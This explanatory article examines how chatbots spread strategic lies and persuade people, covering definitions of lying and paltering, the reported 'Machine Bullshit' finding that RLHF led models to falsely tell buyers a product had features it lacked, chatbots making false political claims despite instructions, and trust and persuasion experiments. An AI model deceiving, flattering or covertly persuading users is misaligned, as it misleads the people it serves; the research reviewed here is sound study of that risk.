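# Persuasive AI and the spread of strategic lies in the information ecosystem

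## What is a strategic lie when an AI system tells it?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change people's beliefs, attitudes or actions by communicating with them. The systems discussed here are mainly chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which converse in ordinary language. People ask them about politics, medicine and money, and some of the answers are false. Some of these false answers are mistakes, but others are strategic lies, which serve somebody's goal, such as selling a product or winning an election. Chatbots are now part of the information ecosystem, meaning the people, media, platforms and machines through which a society produces, checks and passes on information. A falsehood in their answers can therefore spread widely through private conversations.

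### How a chatbot comes to say something

Every chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns to produce text from large amounts of existing text. In the first stage of training, the model adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts well which words come next in websites, books and other writing. It picks up a great deal of knowledge this way, but also myths, because a myth that thousands of websites repeat is a good prediction.

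The model then goes through post-training, which is further training that shapes how it behaves in conversation. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare answers and the model learns to produce more of the kinds they liked. The organisation that runs the chatbot then adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally do not see. Many chatbots also search the web before answering and draw on the pages they retrieve. A falsehood can enter at any of these points.

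### One false claim and its names

Suppose a man who takes prescription tablets for blood pressure asks a chatbot about a herbal capsule that has no effect on it. The chatbot tells him the capsule works just as well as his tablets.

If he believes the answer, the chatbot has persuaded him, at least in the broad sense. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" more narrowly to mean giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and treats deceiving them as manipulation. But real arguments mix the two. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) gives the selective use of facts as a case where there may be no clear line between them, and notes that AI research already uses "persuasion" for both. Experiments mostly measure persuasion in this broad sense.

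Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's reasoning instead of informing it. Philosophers have not agreed on a more exact definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the main theories by whether they emphasize bypassed reason, trickery or pressure, and finds counterexamples to each. Manipulation need not involve a false statement. For example, a chatbot could nag the man about the capsule or keep bringing up his fear of side effects.

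Deception means causing or maintaining a false belief, and lying is one way to attempt it. On the traditional definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out, a liar makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person and intends that person to believe it. The statement may even turn out to be true, since the speaker's belief is what counts. Paltering, which is misleading people with statements that are each true, falls outside this definition. In the entry's example John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill for two weeks. He has, but she also had a date with him the night before. (Experiments have since compared palters with outright falsehoods as means of persuasion.)

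The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay *On Bullshit* identifies the essence of bullshit as "indifference to how things really are". A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, whereas a bullshitter says whatever suits the purpose and may be right by luck. Frankfurt thought bullshit was unavoidable wherever people have to talk about things they do not understand, and a program that has to answer every question is in a similar position. A hallucination is a false statement that a model produces without any goal of misleading.

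The capsule can illustrate most of these.

| How the answer comes about | What to call it |
|---|---|
| Advertisements dominate the training text on herbal remedies, and the model continues in their style | Hallucination |
| Post-training rewarded encouraging answers, and the model gives one whatever its information about the capsule | Bullshit |
| The seller's system prompt demands sales, and the model contradicts a trial report that it has in front of it | A lie, if models can lie |
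| The model reports that blood pressure fell among people who took the capsule in a trial, and omits that it fell as much among those on a dummy pill | Paltering |
| The seller fills the web with fake reviews, and the chatbot finds and repeats them | The seller's lie, which the chatbot passes on |

The man may read the same sentence in every case except the palter, and even palters are hard to spot. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, asked people to label chatbot answers for paltering, vague qualifiers, empty rhetoric and unverified claims. Agreement between the labellers ranged from 0.03 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. To tell the cases apart, one has to know how the AI system produced the answer.

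### Can a model without intentions lie?

A model with no beliefs or intentions cannot lie under a strict reading of the traditional definition, because it cannot disbelieve its own answer or intend anyone to accept it. On a widely accepted account, it cannot even make a statement, since that requires intending the listener to take the words in their standard sense.

People can still lie through an AI system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on lying allows for lies by way of things that are not persons, such as false answers typed into a bank's cash machine, and a seller who writes the capsule claim into a system prompt does much the same. The case is harder when the seller writes only "sell as many capsules as you can" and the model comes up with the claim, because then nobody with intentions made the statement.

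*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) applies the requirement of intention to machines, saying that a model deceives when it deliberately conceals or fabricates facts to create a belief that the model itself considers false. According to Liang and colleagues, who reject this view, Bergstrom and Ogbunu hold that AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense and consider the designers' intent instead.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett takes a more pragmatic view, in which a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having one helps to predict its behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts this view. Suppose the chatbot praises the capsule to customers but leaves it out whenever a doctor asks for effective treatments. Saying that the chatbot knows the capsule is useless then helps to predict what it will do. The paper warns that this method is less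 reliable for language models than for people or animals, because a change of context easily changes what a model seems to believe, and models readily treat the description of a situation as a cue to play a part. A chatbot that praises the capsule under a seller's system prompt might therefore be either lying or playing a salesman.

On a functional definition, whether an AI system's output is a lie depends on what the output was selected for. *Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and colleagues, counts falsehoods as AI "lies" when something actively selects for them. The selection can come from an instruction, a training reward, or a campaigner who tries fifty messages and keeps the one that works. In earlier work on human lying, Smith (2004) similarly defined a lie as behaviour whose function is to give others false information or deprive them of true information.

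This suggests two comparisons. The first changes whether the capsule works while the seller's interest stays the same. If the chatbot would praise the capsule either way, its answer doesn't depend on the facts. The second removes the seller's interest while the facts stay the same. If the praise disappears, the interest was causing it. A hallucinated claim, by contrast, would remain without the seller's interest.

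Liang and colleagues ran an experiment close to the first comparison, using 1,200 simulated shopping scenarios in which an assistant helps a buyer who can see only the prices. They varied whether the assistant's private information listed the feature the buyer wanted as present, absent or unknown in the cheapest product. They compared small language models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. When the information showed that the feature was absent, the share of answers from Llama-3-8b, a Meta model from 2024, that claimed it was present rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. When the information was missing, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

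To test whether the training had confused the model about the facts, the researchers asked it multiple-choice questions and took the probability it gave to each answer as its "effective belief". Their Bullshit Index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation, across many statements, between the model's belief that a statement is true and its claim that it is. The index is near 0 when claims follow beliefs closely, either faithfully (r near +1) or in reverse (r near −1, which is systematic lying), and near 1 when claims have little to do with beliefs. The researchers concluded that the model could mostly still track the truth but had become uncommitted to reporting it. That resembles Frankfurt's bullshitter more than his liar, and nobody had instructed the model to mislead. The models were small and are now old, and the probability of an answer's first token (roughly, its first word) is weak evidence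 of a belief. The index also describes a pattern over many statements, so it cannot classify a single answer.

Another option is to consider only the listener. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) measures deception by the false beliefs that a conversation leaves behind, and finds that this matches human judgments of deception better than four earlier measures. On its own, though, such a measure has difficulty separating a strategic lie from an honest mistake, since both leave the man with the same false belief about his capsule.

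In the functional sense, a strategic lie is a false or misleading statement, including a palter, that a system produces because it serves someone's goal. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls it a "tempting move" to weaken the definition of lying so that it covers systems without the usual psychological states. The philosophical drawback is that the word "lie" normally implies blame, but nobody can be blamed for a functional lie until someone works out who or what selected it. That drawback seems tolerable for studying how falsehoods spread and affect listeners.

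The literature on manipulation contains the same dispute. One can drop the requirement of intent, keep it and conclude that machines do not manipulate, or speak of "manipulation-like" influence. Michael Klenk proposes, in a view also discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, that manipulators are negligent because they do not care whether their method shows people real reasons. An algorithm that keeps whatever wording sells the most capsules would count as a manipulator under this view.

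### Whose goal a falsehood serves

Four parties can supply the goal of the lie. One is a user who runs a campaign and has a chatbot write false posts or talk to the people the campaign targets. The campaign is an influence operation if it is organised, aims to sway a public and hides who is behind it. The people misled are usually not the user instructing the chatbot.

The chatbot's owner has more influence because it controls post-training and the system prompt. In a well-known case from 2025, the political answers of xAI's chatbot Grok changed after edits to its system prompt. An owner can use overt persuasion, in which the chatbot openly argues for a position, or stealth persuasion, in which it inserts arguments into conversations about other topics without disclosing the aim.

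An outsider who controls none of this can still use source planting, which means publishing material where chatbots will learn it in training or find it in a web search, and then repeat it. The fake capsule reviews are an example, and both the user and the chatbot's owner may be victims there.

Unlike the other parties, the training process has a goal only in the functional sense. In the shopping experiment, it rewarded the AI for satisfying customers, and false claims turned out to satisfy them. The parties can also combine, as a seller's fake reviews will do better with a chatbot whose training already favours good news.

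### How AI safety researchers came to the subject

AI safety researchers were writing about persuasion before ChatGPT was released. In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) imagined chatbots that argue for an ideology and "coaches" that advise a human persuader during a conversation. He expected the tools to improve gradually, defences to improve too, and societies to become moderately worse at reasoning together. He gave a 5% chance that this problem was more important than AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

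Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, explained that persuasion is easy to train for because conversations are short and feedback is cheap. At $20 an hour, $100 million buys 30 million ten-minute chats with people who then report their opinions. Barnes also noted that a misleading system can arise without anyone wanting one, because training on naive customer feedback tends to produce a system that tells people what they want to hear. But she argued that evolution should have made people hard to manipulate in brief encounters with strangers, and that political canvassing has small effects. She rated the threat at perhaps a tenth of that from more standard alignment failures.

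One of her remedies was a norm of training models for truthfulness, which Evans and colleagues had proposed the same year in *Truthful AI*. They wanted AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", roughly statements that a system should have been able to recognise as likely false. This standard is easier to enforce than a ban on lying because no one has to prove intent.

### How to read a persuasion experiment

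In 2020 and 2021 there was little direct evidence on how well chatbots persuade. Most of the evidence now comes from randomised experiments, which share a basic design.

Suppose 1,000 people rate, from 0 to 100, how far they agree that the capsule can replace blood pressure tablets. The average is 27. Half of them, chosen at random, then talk to a chatbot that argues for the capsule. The other half, the control group, talk to the same chatbot about cooking. Afterwards the first group averages 38 and the control group 30.

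The persuasive effect is the 8-point difference between the groups at the end, which researchers usually report in percentage points (pp). The first group rose by 11 points, but the control group also rose by 3 without hearing any argument, perhaps because the questionnaire itself made the capsule sound respectable. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, health, trust in doctors and everything else, so the conversation is the likely cause of the gap. Chance also affects the size of the gap. With 500 people in each group and a typical spread of answers, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 11 points.

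Other studies report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the standard deviation here is 25 points, the effect is 8 ÷ 25 = 0.32 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average persuaded person scores higher than about 63% of the control group. This unit lets readers compare studies that use different scales, but the same 8 points would count as 0.5 standard deviations in a group with a standard deviation of only 16 points.

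An effect of 8 points is an average, so everyone may have moved a little, or a few people a lot. It does not mean that 8% of people changed their minds. Simon describes a study of more than 42,000 people in the UK in which political conversations with chatbots moved attitudes by around 10 points out of 100 relative to a control group. In some experiments, researchers count choices instead. If 14% of the persuaded group and 10% of the control group say they would give up their tablets, the effect is 4 percentage points, although a headline writer could truthfully call it a 40% increase. Researchers may also record claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation, whether true or false.

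A survey straight after the chat cannot show whether the effect lasts, so in the better studies researchers question both groups again weeks later. Surveys also record only stated beliefs, which, as Barnes noted, are not always sincere or accurate, so the man in the example could rate the capsule at 60 and still go on taking his tablets.

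## Why do people trust what a chatbot says?

In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 49% of US adults said they use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024 under slightly different wording, and 24% said they do so daily. But people can use a chatbot without believing it. In the sense that matters for persuasion, people trust a chatbot when they are ready to accept its answer or act on it without checking. This trust tracks reliability when people believe accurate answers more readily than inaccurate ones. People may also trust an answer for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as a friendly tone, and those reasons add as much credibility to a strategic lie as to a true statement.

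### How many people take advice from chatbots

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for health depend on the question asked. In the February 2026 Pew survey, 20% of adults said they used chatbots for medical advice. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June survey that asked about eight reasons for doing so, and 34% named at least one. A quarter of adults had used a chatbot to try to find out what was causing their symptoms, and 15% had used one to help decide whether to see a doctor at all. Most people still consult professionals. In a February poll by the health research organisation KFF, about 8 in 10 adults had sought health information from a doctor or other professional in the past year, and about 3 in 10 had sought it from AI (*Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice*, The Star, 2026).

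Fewer people use chatbots for news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), based on surveys in dozens of countries, found that the share of people who get news from chatbots each week rose from 7% to 10% in a year. Only 1% call AI their main news source. The youngest adults are about three times as likely as the oldest to get news from chatbots each week (17% versus 5%).

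People are warier of using chatbots to decide how to vote. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a survey of 1,000 US adults in April, 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, and 63% were uncomfortable with using one to help choose a candidate in November's midterm elections. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 15% of registered voters surveyed in May planned to seek political information from chatbots. Many more people see AI answers without looking for them. In the Pew survey, 60% of adults read the AI summaries above search results.

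### An answer to the exact question

Unlike a search engine, which returns pages written for a general reader, a chatbot can tailor its answer to the details a person gives, such as their medication and their worries, and then answer follow-up questions. In the Reuters Institute's surveys, 42% of people who use chatbots for news ask follow-up questions, and 35% value the sense that they can get an answer to anything.

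Chatbots answer some questions that few other sources cover. Voters interviewed for NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) relied on chatbots for minor races that news outlets barely cover. These voters have little to check the answers against, so an error or a lie would be hard to notice. This evidence consists of people's own reasons for using chatbots, and it explains why the answers appeal to people better than it explains why people believe them.

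### A conversational manner

David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI persuasion, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that chatbots also persuade people by producing factual claims and explaining things clearly. That is useful when the claims are true. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar ran an experiment to test the effect of a conversational style when a chatbot gives people misinformation.

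The researchers told 477 online participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list, received an answer containing false information, and then rated the assistant's credibility. The assistant's style was either more or less conversational. Some participants had no means of checking the answer, some saw a small icon warning of possible errors, some had to click a verification button before continuing, and some could click one if they wished. The researchers randomly assigned about 60 people to each of the eight combinations of style and checking condition.

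In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) reports that participants found the more conversational assistant more credible, even when its claims were plainly wrong, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The result compares two styles, so it does not mean that most people believed the ginger claim. But since the information was false, accuracy cannot explain the extra trust in the chattier style.

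Liao and Sundar explain the effect with the "negative machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical, cannot make subjective judgments and do not detect emotions. The conversational style made people less likely to think this way. If they are right, the style removed a doubt that had little to do with the claim, because whether a machine detects emotions has no bearing on whether ginger treats cancer. The mechanism is less certain than the effect. In an earlier conference abstract on the experiment, Liao and Sundar instead credited social presence, roughly the feeling of dealing with somebody.

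### The appearance of neutrality

Many people assume that a machine is more objective than a person. Chatbots also tend to present answers in a form people associate with facts. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) asked 1,036 US adults what matters when they judge whether information is factual. Of these, 63% said it was extremely or very important that the information include more than one viewpoint, and 56% said the same about it not including opinions. In a study reported by PsyPost, people who believe in conspiracy theories, and who tend to distrust mainstream media, were inclined to trust news chatbots that presented several viewpoints.

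However, a chatbot could easily appear even-handed by setting out the case for and against the herbal capsule while leaving out the one trial that settles the matter. The quality that most people in the AP-NORC survey considered important (71%) was an explanation of how the information was gathered, and chatbots are weaker at providing one. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that the companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or how the models choose sources, which makes it hard to know what biases shape the answers. OpenAI says it monitors its models for bias to keep ChatGPT politically neutral.

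If people trust a chatbot partly because it seems neutral, it should be less persuasive when it no longer does. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this on 2,144 Americans who each held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control has the benefits its supporters hope for. Each participant had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1), which was instructed to argue for the economists' view and stay truthful.

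Before the conversation, one group saw a blank screen. Another read that models have biases that AI companies try to correct. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources favouring the party they opposed. The fourth read a stronger version of that warning, which described the possible political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and included a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party.

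On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points in the group that received no message, by 0.93 after the milder partisan warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one. The stronger warning therefore cut persuasion by 28% (plausible range 16% to 40%). It also reduced the share of people who reversed their view entirely, from 34.4% to 22.1%. The true reduction in persuasion may have been larger, because the 1.20 and the 0.86 both include any change that would have happened without an argument.

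The warned participants wrote more than the others and argued back more, and another language model, used to compare the transcripts, did not rate them as more dismissive. The warning worked about as well on Democrats as on Republicans, and there was no evidence that its effect depended on how much people trusted AI in general. It was designed to make the chatbot look like a political opponent, but most of the chatbot's persuasive effect remained.

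The experiment also shows that distrust of a chatbot can grow even when the chatbot is no less reliable. ChatGPT had the same instructions in every group, but the warning made people more resistant to an argument that most economists would endorse. A politician who calls a chatbot biased could keep voters from believing its errors or from letting it correct their own.

### Memory and repeated use

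Many chatbots can now remember earlier conversations, and people might trust a chatbot more when it has information about them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot kept summaries of the earlier conversations. Another group's had a profile of the user, based on a long questionnaire about personality, life events and habits. The control group's chatbot had only the current day's conversation.

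Participants in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and to see it as more competent and useful, at much the same pace. Repeated sessions affected these ratings more than personalisation did. Perceived closeness rose by 0.19 standard deviations per session, competence by 0.15 and usefulness by 0.12 (a standard deviation here measures how much one person's ratings vary around their own trend).

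Personalisation at first made people less willing to follow advice. After the first session, willingness was 0.35 standard deviations lower in the memory group than in the control group, and 0.41 lower in the profile group. The researchers suggest that a chatbot may seem intrusive when it appears to know someone it has just met. But the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day, and the researchers acknowledge that the difference may have come from the instructions on how to personalise, which both groups' chatbots received. Willingness then rose in every group, fastest in the profile group.

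By the end of the study, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking acquaintances, friends or experts. Those in the control and memory groups had become less comfortable asking people. The study had no group without a chatbot, so practice with the questionnaire could account for part of these trends. About a tenth of those who started dropped out, and people who disliked the chatbot may have been more likely to leave.

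This growing trust could still be reasonable if people were learning from experience that the advice was good. But five days is a short time to learn whether relationship advice is good, and feeling helped is a poor test. Among the people in Kikuchi and colleagues' survey who use chatbots for health, 47% find the information extremely or very helpful and only 5% find it unhelpful, but a patient can find an explanation of lab results helpful without being able to tell whether it is correct. People may also trust a chatbot on one subject because it helped them with another. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, told NPR that he uses ChatGPT for meal planning and job hunting, and he went on to discuss his ballot with it for hours, although a good meal plan is weak evidence that a chatbot is reliable about a Senate candidate.

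In the Reuters Institute's survey data, 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Users may have learned from experience that the news is mostly right, or people who already trusted chatbots may have been more likely to start using them. Either would explain the gap, but only in the first case would users' trust be based on how reliable the chatbots are.

### The effort of checking

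Readers who check every answer don't need to trust the chatbot, but checking takes time, and saving time is one of the main reasons people use one. In the Reuters Institute's surveys, 39% of those who use chatbots for news say they are faster than other ways of getting it. Across the 27 countries where the institute asked about original sources, 9% of people use chatbots for news and 4% say they always or often click through to those sources. That suggests that somewhat under half of these users check regularly, and the true share may be lower because people tend to overstate habits that sound responsible. Those who do click through are more likely than users of search engines or social media to do so to verify the news or learn about its source.

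The way a chatbot answers can make its claims easier or harder to check. When the States United Democracy Center, a US organisation that works on elections, put common voter questions to ChatGPT and Google's AI, the answers directed people to their state's official election website less than half the time.

The second part of Liao and Sundar's experiment examined the effect of making checks easy. The warning icon by itself did not help. Trust fell only among participants who clicked a verification button, who were also less likely to accept the false claims. When checking was optional, nearly half of participants checked. That share would probably be lower in ordinary use, where checking takes more than one click and nobody has been asked to test a new product. People who chose to click may also have been more suspicious from the start, which would exaggerate the benefit of the optional button.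 Because the assistant was spreading misinformation, the study could not show whether checking helps people tell true answers from false ones or makes them doubt everything.

### Where trust does follow quality

Some findings do show that people respond to the quality of what they read. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Landes and others in which people followed moral advice from an AI much less often when its justification was bad. Their own study ended with a task in which the chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Participants expected a bonus that depended partly on their answers. Those with personalised chatbots accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the control group did. The memory group accepted somewhat more of the plausible ones (0.17 standard deviations), but this result was exploratory and might be due to chance.

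So people can reject an answer when they can see its flaw, and checking the answer can reveal the flaw. Otherwise, the experiments mostly show that trust depends on things other than accuracy, such as a chatty style, a rumour that the chatbot is partisan or a few days of using it. A competent strategic lie would have a plausible justification and no obvious flaw, so readers would have only those cues to judge it by.

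Widespread scepticism about AI does not keep people from relying on chatbots. In the Pew survey, more Americans expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years than to benefit it, even as use rose. Johnson described ChatGPT to NPR as a "people pleaser" that goes along with whatever the user leans towards, a tendency that post-training can instil. Batista worries that such a chatbot may pick out whatever supports the user's existing leaning, leaving a voter more confident without having learned much.

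## How persuasive are language models compared with people and advertisements?

In early experiments, language models were about as persuasive as ordinary people. In more recent ones, chatbots were more persuasive than campaign advertisements and, in typed conversation, more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. Most of the chatbots' effect on opinions fades within months.

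### Early findings of parity

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared language models directly with human persuaders. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude Sonnet 3.7. On average the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, a difference that chance could easily produce. An older analysis by Huang and Wang covered 121 experiments with various kinds of AI communicator. According to the summary in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, it found that AI changed attitudes and behaviour as much as humans did but was less effective at changing what people intended to do.

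The studies' results varied considerably, and Hölbling and colleagues estimated that 76% of this variation reflected real differences between the studies. Seven of the twelve comparisons tested a single written message, mostly from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and only five let the model hold a conversation. Models seemed more persuasive in conversation, but twelve results were too few to separate the effect of conversation from those of the model and the topic.

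Two of the conversational experiments suggest that AI may be more persuasive than people. Salvi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 argue about politics with people online, and it did at least as well as human opponents. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 3.5 was better at influencing people's quiz answers than humans who could earn a bonus for persuading. The human persuaders in both experiments were ordinary online workers.

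### Voters in three countries

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots on a subject people hold strong opinions about. Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans rated their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). They also chose the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them and explained their views on it. A chatbot using GPT-4o and web search received these answers, then argued for one of the two candidates, picked at random, over three rounds of messages. Its instructions were to be respectful and factual.

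Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that conversations about policy with a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris and likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. The larger shift was about four times the effect of video advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. In the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the overall effect at around 2 to 3 points and estimate that political advertising realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

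The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points before the 2025 elections, among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. David Rand, a senior author, called that "a shockingly large effect". Some of the figures for voting intentions should be read with care because they compare two groups that heard opposite arguments. Canadians who had talked to the chatbot for Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than those who had talked to the chatbot for Pierre Poilievre. Compared with people's own answers before the conversation, Carney's support rose by 5.0 points. In the US, the same before-and-after comparison showed a rise of 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump.

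Lin and colleagues surveyed the American participants again more than a month later, and 84% responded. Those whose preferences had changed most right after the chat were still further from their starting point than the others, and about a third of the change remained. Directly comparing the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups gave a similar estimate, 26% of the original effect, but this was too imprecise to rule out no lasting effect.

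The Americans may also have been less guarded than voters would be with a campaign's chatbot. The researchers told them that the AI was "neutral and non-judgemental", although the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), describes participants as aware that it would try to persuade them. If they believed the chatbot was neutral, that probably made it more persuasive, as DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment suggests.

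The chatbots made false claims despite instructions to be factual, and those arguing for the candidate on the right made more in all three countries. When another AI model rated the accuracy of their statements from 0 to 100, the pro-Trump chatbot scored 22.5 points lower than the pro-Harris one. The gap was about 6 points in Poland and 3 in Canada. Twelve other models showed the same asymmetry when the researchers had them write opening replies to the American participants. Vargiu and Nai attribute this asymmetry to imbalances in what the models "know".

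The AI rater's judgments of news articles correlated with those of professional fact-checkers at 0.79, higher than the fact-checkers' agreement with one another (0.62). A balanced group of Democrats and Republicans also tended to agree with its ratings of the chatbots' statements. But the scores reflect more than falsehood. The rater gave 0 out of 100 to a passage praising Trump's integrity and to one praising Harris's transparency, partly for bias in both cases. In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the manuscript's title at the time, a referee asked whether praise for a candidate's competence can be fact-checked at all.

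### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

The comparison with advertisements in that study relied on earlier experiments with different participants. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) made the comparison within one experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In August 2025 they assigned 12,988 Americans to one of two issues. The first was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Some participants watched a human advocate argue for eligibility in a 30-to-60-second video, others talked to a chatbot that argued for the same policy, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

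The advocate's video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. On the second issue, chatbots arguing against a $15 minimum wage had an effect of 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for the advertisement. The researchers had to estimate the advertisement's effect because a technical fault had blanked it out, so they took the result from their earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the samples. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), which reported that earlier work, found that an older Claude model did no better than human persuasion.

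Advertisements did far better here than the usual estimate of under one point, probably because participants had to pay attention, answered immediately afterwards, and were asked about a policy instead of their vote. The conversations also took longer than the video, which lasted a minute at most. A typical conversation ran to seven turns, in which the chatbot wrote more than 600 words. The result therefore shows that a conversation persuades people more than one viewing of an advertisement, but a campaign can show an advertisement to many people who would never start a conversation.

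In November 2025, the researchers compared four newer models on 6,157 people, with each chatbot arguing against the participant's existing view. They told half of the chatbots simply to persuade and the other half to rely on information.

| Model | Overall effect (pp) | Plain instruction (pp) | Information instruction (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
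| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Each overall figure could be wrong by 6 to 10 points because effects differed so much between issues and between the two sides. On the minimum wage alone, where the estimates were more precise, Claude still led Grok, with 16.7 points to Grok's 10.7. Claude's first place depends on the instruction, though, since GPT-5 did best with the plain one. All these models are now at least a year old, so the ranking is weak evidence of how their successors would compare. Refusals did not hinder persuasion, as Claude declined to argue for its assigned side in only one conversation, where it discussed both sides.

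### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Advertisements and arguments from random online workers are both weak forms of persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited the best human persuaders they could find and gave them time and money to prepare. Their four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and consisted of 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners.

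In the first three experiments, each listener rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 and then had a typed conversation with either a human or an AI model, without being told which. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. They were told to pack their arguments with information, the strategy that had worked best in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes.

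| Human persuaders | Number | Selection and preparation | Effect over control (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None, with a £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Best performers among 1,154 entrants to a four-round tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | At least semifinalists at a major international competition, with about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
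| Professional canvassers | 19 | About 10,000 career conversations each, with the issues 7 days in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | Debaters from the row above the canvassers, after 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions and chose the policies that every group argued for. Every group except the random laypeople competed for a top prize of £1,000. Even so, no individual layperson or debater did better than the AI average. The best, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI. Among listeners who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

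Coaching gave the debaters a close look at their opponent. They could talk to the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the listener. At any point in an old transcript, they could also see what the AI would have written in their place. They went on to write longer messages with more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which may be chance. Measured within each experiment, the AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 4.6 in the table differs because it uses an average of the AI's results over three experiments.)

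In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied mainly on stories, the listener's values or attentive questions. These warmer conversations were no more persuasive than the ones built on facts, and the AI was 6.0 points more persuasive than the humans who used them.

The format still favored the AI. The human persuaders were strangers to the people they were messaging and had to write every message on the spot, because the researchers had disabled pasting to keep out AI-generated text. The canvassers, whose job depends on personal contact, couldn't be seen or heard. Friends, doctors or experienced politicians might be more persuasive, and so might the same persuaders in person.

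### Speed and volume

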